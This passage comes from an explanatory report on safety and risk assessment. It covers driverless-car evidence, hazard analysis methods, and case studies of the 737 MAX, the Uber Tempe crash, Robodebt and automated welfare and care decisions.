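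The formula also fails to account for hazards that affect many cars at once, because it assumes that each mile is an independent trial. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that some Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Millions of uneventful miles with working signals had provided little evidence of how the cars would behave in the outage. A faulty update would likewise reach the whole fleet at once.

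Regulators can also be slow to act on evidence gathered after release. San Francisco's fire department was publicly complaining in 2023 that robotaxis got in its crews' way. In January 2026, after the power cut, Representative Lori Trahan told a House hearing that Congress needed more data on unexpected stoppages and their effect on emergency crews. NHTSA's letter came six months later and was not binding. It named no company and set no standard, as a law firm's round-up notes (Mondaq, 2026), but called developers to meetings by the end of the month. A bill in Congress would create a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and a power to clear driverless cars from an area within two minutes, but it would give NHTSA two years to write the minimum standards.

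Recalls can be slower still. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars for an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, roughly a decade after its engineers first encountered the fault. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Software updates make repairs much faster, since a company can update every car overnight, but they do less to speed up what took most of those years, which was connecting scattered incidents and admitting that they had one cause. Even an obvious signal may not be enough to prevent another accident. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first, while the type was still flying.

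The motorway case went better. *Data* reports that federal records listed no Phoenix crash connected with motorway construction when Waymo suspended the service in May 2026. The company or someone watching its cars had noticed dangerous driving before it hurt anyone there, which is how in-service monitoring should work.

Harm during the learning period also counts against this approach. If a fleet were twice as deadly as human drivers, it would kill about six people over the 250 million miles needed for proof, compared with three for human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars early, when they are only slightly better than human drivers, prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That result depends on the cars being at least slightly better when released, and the miles that would prove it are driven only afterwards.

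### Asking for both

People who want both kinds of evidence start from that gap. A developer whose car has driven a million test miles without a death has shown only that it kills no more than 300 people per 100 million miles, about 250 times the human rate. Nobody would remove the driver on that evidence alone, so the decision must rest on something like a safety case. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, took this position in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, telling the government to build "a strong safety foundation" first and to rest the framework for driverless vehicles on it.

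Both sides have conceded more than their slogans suggest. Waymo has the best record of any fleet, yet it says that its crash data cannot settle whether a new release is "safe enough". It argues that the release is safe enough in a safety case beforehand, then uses the crash data to check whether its process works. Kalra and Paddock said that test-driving *alone* could not provide the necessary evidence, and called for new methods of testing. Morrison, whose agency depends on recalls, now wants tests of specific driving skills so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. On the other side, supporters of safety cases accept that a safety case cannot demonstrate a death rate as low as a human driver's, and they want developers to revise the argument as evidence arrives. Teoh and colleagues, who produced the best independent evidence for driverless cars, add that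 beating human drivers does not make a system "safe", because the human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones.

The remaining dispute is over whether an official must read the safety case before release, and which data a company must hand over afterwards. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, would require developers to write safety cases but let them certify these themselves. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected at the January hearing that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. Some members who voted against the bill thought its reporting requirements were too weak. A law with both defects would require evidence from before and after release but make little of it public.

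The right balance also depends on the size of the fleet. The hospital shuttle covers about 27,000 miles a year, so it would need more than 9,000 years to drive 250 million miles. Its operator can and should learn from near misses, hard braking and blocked junctions. But if the shuttle is one of a kind, almost all the evidence on whether it will kill someone has to come from work done before it carries passengers.

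## How hazards are searched for and which kinds are missed

The first step before the shuttle carries passengers is to list its hazards. People asked to name dangers tend to think first of those they have met before, so engineers use methods that take them through a system in a fixed order. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, report that industry has over 100 such methods but that analysts regularly use only a few. Fault tree analysis starts from a harm, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part. HAZOP starts from the behaviour the designers intended, and STPA starts from a command.

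### Fault trees and failure modes

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top of a page and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst joins causes with AND if they must occur together and with OR if any one of them is enough. They repeat the question for each cause until every branch ends in a basic event, such as a broken cable.

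For the shuttle, the top event might be "the shuttle does not brake for a person in its path". Either the sensors miss the person, or the computer does not order braking, or the brakes do not work. Suppose the shuttle has a camera and a laser scanner, and two separate brake circuits. The last step is to find the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Here there are three:

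- The camera and the laser scanner both miss the person.
- The computer does not order braking.
- Both brake circuits fail.

If each sensor misses one person in 100, each brake circuit fails once in 1,000 attempts, and someone gives the computer a figure of once in 10,000, then

probability of no braking ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0002

or about once in 5,000. The tree makes two weak points visible. The computer forms a cut set by itself, with a figure that somebody had to guess. The first product also assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If a cloud of steam from a street drain blinds both of them once in 1,000 events, steam becomes a fourth cut set and the total rises sixfold, past the developer's limit of once in 1,000.

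The blocked ambulance is not in this tree, because the shuttle brakes correctly. To find it, someone would have to draw another tree with "a patient dies in a delayed ambulance" at the top.

FMEA works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts, writes down how each can fail, and traces each failure up to its effect on the whole vehicle. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scoring, in which the analyst rates severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 125.

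A dirty camera lens on the shuttle might score 5 for severity, 4 for frequency and 2 for how hard it is to notice, giving 5 × 4 × 2 = 40. A door chime that often fails without anyone noticing might score 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. A team working in order of score would fix the chime first, although only the lens can kill someone. FMEA examines parts thoroughly, but only one failure at a time, so engineers often combine it with fault trees. FMEA is also poorly suited to finding hazards that arise when every part works as intended.

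### Guide words and commands

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is common in chemical plants. A leader and five or six people from different disciplines take a statement of what the design should do and combine it with guide words to produce deviations. In a plant, "more" applied to pressure leads to a discussion of burst vessels. For the shuttle, the team might start from the statement "when the weather passes its limits, the shuttle halts and the supervisor moves it to the kerb":

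- "No" suggests that the shuttle drives on over ice, perhaps because its thermometer measures the air and not the road.
- "Late" suggests that it halts after it has entered a junction.
- "More" suggests that all four shuttles halt at once.
- "Other than" suggests that it halts somewhere other than the kerb, such as across the hospital gate.

The last item prompts the team to consider the ambulance if someone on the team knows that ambulances use that gate. The guide words are only prompts, and the team members must supply the knowledge, so it would help the developer to invite a hospital porter.

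Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to fix the faults she sees in older methods. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is its guide for practitioners. The analyst treats safety as a matter of control and looks for commands that would be dangerous even if nothing had broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the work into four steps. The first is to define the purpose of the analysis, meaning the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.

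In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The shuttle's computer commands the motor and brakes and gets feedback from sensors. The supervisor commands the computer and gets feedback from four screens. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives a worked example of a train's door controller, which has to track whether the train is moving, whether it is level with the platform and whether someone is in the doorway. The correct value for any of these may be "unknown".

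The third step is to take every command and look for circumstances that would make it unsafe in one of four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | "Halt", from the shuttle's computer | "Move off", from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A person is in the path | The shuttle is standing in a junction |
| Given when it is dangerous | An ambulance is behind the shuttle at the hospital gate | A child is crouching by the wheel, out of the cameras' view |
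| Too early or too late | The shuttle has already entered the junction | Three other shuttles came first |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The fog thins for a second and the shuttle restarts | The shuttle carries on past the kerb |

Finally, the analyst asks why a controller would give each unsafe command. The computer might stop in front of the ambulance because no sensor faces backwards, or because nobody wrote a requirement about emergency vehicles.

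STPA identifies the ambulance hazard more directly than the other three methods, provided the developer has done the first step, listing losses, well. If the list includes only collisions, the analyst will not class halting at the gate as an unsafe command and will miss the hazard. STPA also has no step for ranking hazards or estimating their probability, as Sulaman and colleagues note, so it cannot by itself show that a design meets a limit such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

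### Giving the same system to different analysts

Advocates of STPA say that the older methods miss software hazards because their inventors were thinking of component failures. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that attempts to extend those methods to software have all failed in practice. A few researchers have tested such claims by applying different methods to the same system.

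Abdulkhaleq and Wagner gave 21 students at the University of Stuttgart three systems to analyse: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the device that warns pilots of other aircraft. Three groups of seven each used every method once, on a different system each time, with two hours of training and two hours to write software safety requirements.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
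|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100 per cent, so the researchers apparently counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. That column therefore measures how much each group wrote, and nobody had a complete list of the real dangers to compare it with. The second column is better evidence that STPA prompts people to look in more places, but STPA's lead over FMEA in that column is modest. The comparison uses only nine reports, all written by beginners.

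Sulaman and colleagues found even less difference. Two experienced analysts separately analysed a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes, one using FMEA and the other STPA. They found 21 and 22 hazards, of similar kinds, and the FMEA analyst did find software hazards. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because the STPA analyst had twice recorded as one hazard what the FMEA analyst recorded as two. The combined list had 30 different hazards, so each analyst missed at least eight.

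The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If that analyst also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is twice the length of the FMEA list, which has 19 entries once the two doubled hazards are merged:

estimated total = 19 ÷ (11 ÷ 22) = 38

By this estimate, about eight hazards are on neither list. Biologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch, then see how many marked fish appear in a second. The true number of missed hazards is probably higher, because a hazard that is obvious to one analyst is likely to be obvious to the other. Because only one analyst used each method, we also can't tell whether the lists differ because of the methods or the analysts.

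An earlier European project suggests that the results of a risk analysis depend heavily on who does it. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven expert teams' assessments of the same ammonia store. All seven found the most important hazardous events, although the scenarios they studied differed substantially in detail. Their frequency estimates differed far more, ranging for the rupture of one pipe from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a factor of 20,000. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, from 10 to 900 metres, and different shares of the year in which it was in use. They agreed much better on which accidents were the most and least likely, so a ranking from such an analysis deserves more trust than any single figure in it.

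A hazard that nobody expects tests a method better than a familiar one such as ammonia. In a case reported by Thomas (2018) in *Digital I&C*, analysts applied STPA to a controller for a steam-driven pump that cools a nuclear reactor, without knowing that the pump had once malfunctioned even though no part had failed. They identified the problem, which came from the controller opening the steam valve further when the turbine was already too fast. One possible cause on their list was a signal that reached the controller at the wrong moment during start-up, but somebody would still have had to pick it out from many others, including broken sensors and damaged communication lines.

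The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then gave 59 of its staff a course in the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that the staff found real design flaws that teams using older methods had overlooked. John Thomas, who led both exercises, co-wrote the handbook and has an interest in the result. But the commission's participants, who wrote the part of the report on next steps, were more cautious. They said that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it, and that the commission had no criteria for judging that competence in a company's submission.

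These studies give a developer good reason to use two methods and two teams, and to doubt any claim that either team's list of hazards is complete. They are too small to show that STPA finds more hazards than the alternatives in professional use.

### The flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners. On each flight, a false reading from one sensor caused software named MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

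Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. When the nose was high, the engines produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to pull the nose higher still. MCAS compensated by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail, to push the nose down. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight.

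In the first design, MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed a second signal showing that the aircraft was turning or pulling up hard, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if the stabiliser moved without cause, and classed the result as "major" in normal flight. They assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within about four seconds.

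Indonesia's accident investigators noted that the process required a detailed FMEA and fault tree only for failures classed as hazardous or catastrophic, so this failure, classed as major, did not need them. The rule that no single broken part may cause a catastrophe did not apply either, because nobody had classed the failure as catastrophic. A major failure may occur once in 100,000 flight hours, which allows 12 false activations a year in a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If crews always recover, nobody gets hurt, but if one crew in ten does not, the fleet loses more than one aircraft a year.

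In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the need for the second signal and raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have stopped by itself after about two seconds under the old limit but could run for more than nine under the new one. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5. If the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their control columns, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

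Boeing judged that the larger movement was no more dangerous, since the stabiliser has less force at low speed, and did not redo the failure analysis it had given to the FAA. It also had a warning about reaction time from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and described the result as catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the main causes, along with flawed design criteria and production pressure.

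The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests Boeing used to set the hazard class reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. The test pilots therefore faced one problem at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

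Boeing's engineers had thus named the hazard, as had the authors of the Nimrod safety case, but they rated it too low and did not go back to it when the design changed. Each of the four methods could have led them back at a different step:

- In a fault tree for "the stabiliser forces the nose down", the last step would have produced a cut set with one false sensor reading and one slow crew.
- In an FMEA, the effects column for the sensor would have put the moving stabiliser, the shaking column and the two disagreement warnings in a single row, which is how the crews met them.
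- In a HAZOP, the word "more" would have made the team ask how far the stabiliser could travel, and "late" what would happen if the pilots were slow.
- In STPA, "nose down" at a normal angle of attack is an unsafe command in the third step. The fourth step would have traced it to the single sensor, and then to pilots whose picture of the aircraft was incomplete because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

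All four methods would have produced a milder assessment if engineers had applied them only to the 0.6-degree version. For this accident, the choice of method mattered less than the decision not to repeat the analysis.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car driven by Uber's software, with a safety operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Uber had not provided for this hazard.

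The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk.

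With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was coming. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause after such a detection so that false alarms would not cause hard braking. By the end of the pause, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and in that case the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow gradually. The car had been travelling at about 43 mph and hit Herzberg at about 39. By a rough calculation, full braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph, which pedestrians usually survive.

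Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, to prevent interference between the two systems, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator was the safeguard against every weakness in the software, and had been watching a television show on a phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. An FMEA of the car's parts would have revealed little, since they all worked as designed. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "other than" to the assumption that pedestrians cross at crossings would probably have found the hazard early.

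### Gaps that recur

Both developers ended their analysis by assuming that a person would correct the problem. The shuttle's developer does the same by giving the supervisor fifteen seconds to respond. An analyst may also rely on automation to make up for a failure to alert the person. In the collision-warning study by Sulaman and colleagues, the STPA analyst rated a missing warning to the driver as "negligible" because the automatic brakes would then prevent the collision. If the analyst of the brakes had also counted on the driver, each failure would have been dismissed because of the other safeguard. Leveson adds that today's operators mostly supervise automation, and make mistakes because they are confused about what it is doing. An analyst cannot represent that confusion with a standard reaction time.

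Confusion is more likely when several alarms sound at once, and a single fault can set off many. An analyst who assesses each alarm separately may find each one manageable. The test has to reproduce the original cause and all its effects, which Boeing's test did not do. For the shuttle, that means simulating fog along the whole route and watching how the supervisor handles four screens.

Another gap is the treatment of software as a part that breaks at some rate, as in the once-in-10,000 figure for the shuttle's computer. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) traces this to the use of methods designed for hardware, whose parts, unlike software, fail at random. MCAS and Uber's one-second pause both did what their programmers intended, so a failure rate for either program would have been close to zero and would not have reflected the danger.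 A fault tree is more useful if it covers whether the requirement was right.

Hazards also arise from interactions between parts that have not failed. The reactor pump, the two braking systems in the Uber car and the shuttle at the hospital gate are examples. The car industry now has a standard for hazards that occur without a failure, ISO 21448, and fault trees have extensions for human error, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). These help, but an analyst still has to think of the combination that creates the hazard.

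A sound analysis can also be applied to conditions it did not cover. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing pointed regulators to MCAS's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version compared two sensors, so its record was weak evidence about a version that relied on one. Khlaaf recommends defining the operating conditions first and then searching for hazards within them. In Tempe, this would have required someone to record whether people crossed the roads outside crosswalks.

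Even a correct analysis becomes outdated when the developer changes the design, as Boeing did, or when the system's surroundings change, as they did for the Michigan hospital's sepsis software. Leveson says accidents usually follow a planned or unplanned change. She proposes that developers record the assumptions behind the analysis and monitor whether each still holds, because the usual warning signs, such as leaks in a chemical plant, would not have revealed the growing danger in the major accidents of recent decades.

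Finally, hazard searches tend to miss organisational hazards, such as Uber's managers cutting the crew to one or the production pressure the House committee describes at Boeing. Fault trees and FMEA start from events and parts, so managers' decisions seldom appear in them, and the comparison of the ammonia teams excluded managerial factors. STPA allows the analyst to include managers as controllers. The analyst can then treat "release the new version" as a command that is unsafe if the failure analysis describes the old version. Few developers will want their own managers in the diagram, and analysts who work for those managers will find it hard to insist.

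### Hindsight

Critics of accident inquiries object that finding the hazard looks easy once the outcome is known. An investigator reasons backwards from the crash along one path, whereas the engineers had thousands of possible paths to consider and nothing to show which would be fatal. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents in complex systems come from behaviour that designers did not foresee, since they would probably have removed it if they had. Boeing's four-second assumption also looked less reckless at the time, because the industry and the FAA had long accepted that pilots respond quickly to a runaway stabiliser. The committee reports that both Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant with the rules.

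Kroll and colleagues reply that in many disasters people knew of the danger beforehand and did not act on it. The best evidence for this is what people wrote down before the accident. In Boeing's case, the evidence includes the 2012 simulator session and a December 2015 email in which an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) also gave a more general warning, in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, that the standard assessment process for civil aircraft had limited effectiveness for complex modern designs. Their paper was not about MCAS, but it predicted trouble of this kind.

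Such records answer the objection only in part, because they are collected after a crash. The House committee received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Nobody collects that much material about an aircraft that never crashes, and its files may well contain just as many worried emails about dangers that came to nothing. Without those files for comparison, it is impossible to say how often a warning like the one of December 2015 proves right. Blind tests like the one on the reactor pump are a fairer way to judge a method. They would be more convincing if researchers ran them on many systems, including some with no known fault, and also counted false alarms.

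Assessors can find some of the gaps without foresight. They can compare the date and figures of the analysis with the design about to enter service. For the 737 MAX, this would have shown a limit of 0.6 degrees in the analysis and 2.5 degrees in the aircraft. They can also identify every step in the analysis that depends on a person acting in time, and ask who has tested it and which alarms were sounding during the test. In Tempe, an assessor could have found the gap by spending an evening beside the road and watching where people crossed.

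## Risk assessment of systems that decide about people

A program that decides who gets a benefit or whose tax return gets an audit harms people when it makes a wrong or unlawful decision about them. This harm is harder to see than a collision, which leaves a damaged car and often a police report. A wrongful refusal letter looks the same as a correct one, and the agency counts the case as closed. The recipient may not know that a program was involved, or may lack the records, time or money to object. A mistaken rule also gives the same wrong answer in every file it fits, whereas a tired official's mistake affects one file.

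Engineers' methods for finding hazards could work for systems that decide about people if analysts started from the right losses, such as a person having to repay money that the law let them keep. But assessors tend to check whether the program is accurate, secure and even-handed, and a program can pass all three checks and still be based on an unlawful rule.

### An unlawful calculation: Robodebt

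In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using a program, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments from as far back as 2010. People on unemployment benefit had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as their earnings rose. The tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The program spread that total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings in each one. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that this "income averaging", as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

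Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June. Australia's financial year runs from July and has 26 fortnights. She earned 2,000 dollars in each of the first 13 and nothing in the other 13, and she reported this correctly. Averaging gives her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Take round figures close to the rules of the time: a benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight, no deduction for the first 100 dollars of earnings, and a deduction of 60 cents for each dollar above that. Then

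calculated entitlement = 550 − 0.6 × (1,000 − 100) = 10 dollars a fortnight

false debt = 13 × (550 − 10) = 7,020 dollars

She owes nothing. The same formula gives the right answer for someone who really earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so a tester who tried it only on people with steady wages would have found no fault. But unemployment benefit goes mainly to people whose earnings are not steady.

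The department also left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips or bank statements that were several years old. By late 2016 the program was opening about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as staff had previously carried out in a year.

The department's planning minute of June 2014 did not mention legislation as an obstacle, according to LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers. That November another department, Social Services, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". SBS, a public broadcaster, reports that Social Services did not pass the advice on. Once the scheme was running, numerous tribunal decisions went against income averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Each decision was equivalent to an incident report, but it settled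 only one person's debt, and the department kept the formula.

The Australian government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone in November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. By then the government had recovered more than 750 million dollars from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS. The government counts more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the commission.

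The program did what its designers wanted, so testing the software against its specification would have found no fault. A safety case or similar written argument would have needed a claim such as "the person owes every debt we raise", with a legal opinion as evidence, and the only relevant opinion contradicted that claim. The contradiction might have stopped an honest department. But the commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes little interest in legality, a rushed start, and dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. Such a department could also have left the legal advice out of its own assessment, so someone outside it would have had to ask for the opinion before the first letter went out.

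### Predicting cost instead of need

The wrong premise can also be in what a program predicts. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to offer extra care to some patients. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the patients with the highest scores were offered help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Predicting cost had looked reasonable because sick people's care costs more and every hospital has billing records.

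Two patients may have the same heart disease. One sees a specialist every two months, and the care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and can't take time off work, and the care costs $5,000. A program that ranks patients by forecast cost places the first one higher. Its forecasts may be exactly right for both patients, so an assessor who checked them against later bills would approve the program.

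The share of Black patients among those selected for extra care would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if the program had used a closer measure of need, according to Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. They argue that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen its target can certify an unequal policy. They call this "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and returns to the public with the authority of an audit. They want every audit to record who defined the problem, which alternatives were considered, and what the program uses as a stand-in for the real goal.

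Auditors would have trouble enforcing a check of the prediction target, since the agency or company that chose the target often hires them. The check itself is easier. Obermeyer and his colleagues compared a health algorithm's risk scores with the patients' actual illnesses, and any developer with access to health records could do the same before release.

New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software. The audits compare how often the software favours applicants of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.9. This ratio does not measure whether those selected can do the job, and software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1. A program trained on a company's past choices will mostly learn which applicants its managers used to prefer.

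### An assessor who cannot change the result

Supporters of automated decisions often answer such worries by saying that a human makes the final decision, but since November 2025 Australia has run a system in which a trained person examines each case and cannot change the outcome.

An Australian system decides how much public money older people get for care at home. An assessor interviews the person, by phone in about 24 per cent of cases, and fills in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then turns the answers into one of eight funding levels. These range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, a critique by outside experts published in Hindustan Times. A mistake of one level can therefore cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. The assessor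 can write notes, but the algorithm does not use them.

Internal papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law show that assessors who plan to recommend continuing support at home must accept the level that the algorithm produces. They may override it only to recommend something else, such as end-of-life care or a residential home.

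The department had a serious reason for not letting assessors freely replace the result, because doing so would bring back some of the variation seen under the old system. Officials told a Senate inquiry that under that system people with similar needs got very different amounts, depending on where they lived and who assessed them, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported. Nationally, between 20 and 25 per cent of packages were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent.

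The department lacked evidence that the algorithm was good enough to work without human decision-makers. In 2023 it tried the questionnaire in 22,002 assessments and hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the data were fit for purpose. Taylor Fry considered a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without any effect on funding. It wrote that whether the system could work without a human decision-maker was out of scope.

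Just before the launch, officials drafted answers to questions assessors might ask. One was how anyone would know the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement to correct it. The draft answer began with the 22,000 assessments. Boeing had similarly pointed regulators to the record of a military version of MCAS that compared two sensors.

Experts whose critique appeared in Hindustan Times say the department could have answered the question by assessing many people, recording the care they needed, and then checking whether people who received that care did well. They found no public sign that it had done so. Instead, specialists had estimated how much support each set of answers deserved.

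People then began to ask for reviews. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since the launch, against 170 in the whole of the last financial year under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 215 |
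| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

Of the decisions that reviewers either upheld or changed, they changed 59 per cent. This is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. The total number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because many frail people will never ask for a review and the reviewers have to apply the same rules as the algorithm.

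Nobody knows the true rate, partly because the department had removed the best way to measure it. If assessors could record when they disagreed with the algorithm and why, each record would be evidence of how it performs in use, and clusters of disagreements would show where it fails. Officials could not tell the senators how often the assessors' delegates, who formally approve each decision, had challenged a result. The department planned to monitor overrides, but its purpose was to correct assessors who used them against the guidance.

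In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he noted that the department's trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that officials had not understood important parts of the rules they had drawn up, and might still not understand them.

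He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate. The government has so far offered less. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review is due in the first half of that year. Assessors can also now reopen an assessment and amend the answers, which The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes as a way around the ban. But assessors who know which level a person needs may be tempted to adjust the answers until the algorithm produces it, and the department would then refine its algorithm using those adjusted answers. Allowing overrides with a written reason and a second signature would preserve most of the consistency without distorting the data.

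### A test that is right 90 per cent of the time

Programs that look for fraud can flag more honest people than dishonest ones, even if the rule is lawful and the target is right. Suppose an agency screens a million claimants, of whom 2 per cent are committing fraud, with a program that is right 90 per cent of the time for honest and dishonest claimants alike. The program would flag 18,000 claimants who are committing fraud and 98,000 who are not.

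| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
| All claimants | 116,000 | 884,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 116,000 people whom the program flags, 18,000, or about 16 per cent, committed fraud. The other 98,000 did nothing wrong. They outnumber the fraudsters because only 2 per cent of claimants commit fraud, a proportion statisticians call the base rate, so a small error rate among the honest produces a large number of false flags. "Right 90 per cent of the time" is also a poor description of such a program, since one that never flagged anybody would be right 98 per cent of the time.

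For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the program would have to flag fewer than 2 per cent of honest claimants instead of 10. Having an investigator check each flagged case helps a good deal. If the investigator is also right 90 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the program's, 16,200 guilty and 9,800 innocent people remain, so 62 per cent are guilty. But their mistakes are probably related, because the investigator reads the same faulty income records and knows that the program flagged the case.

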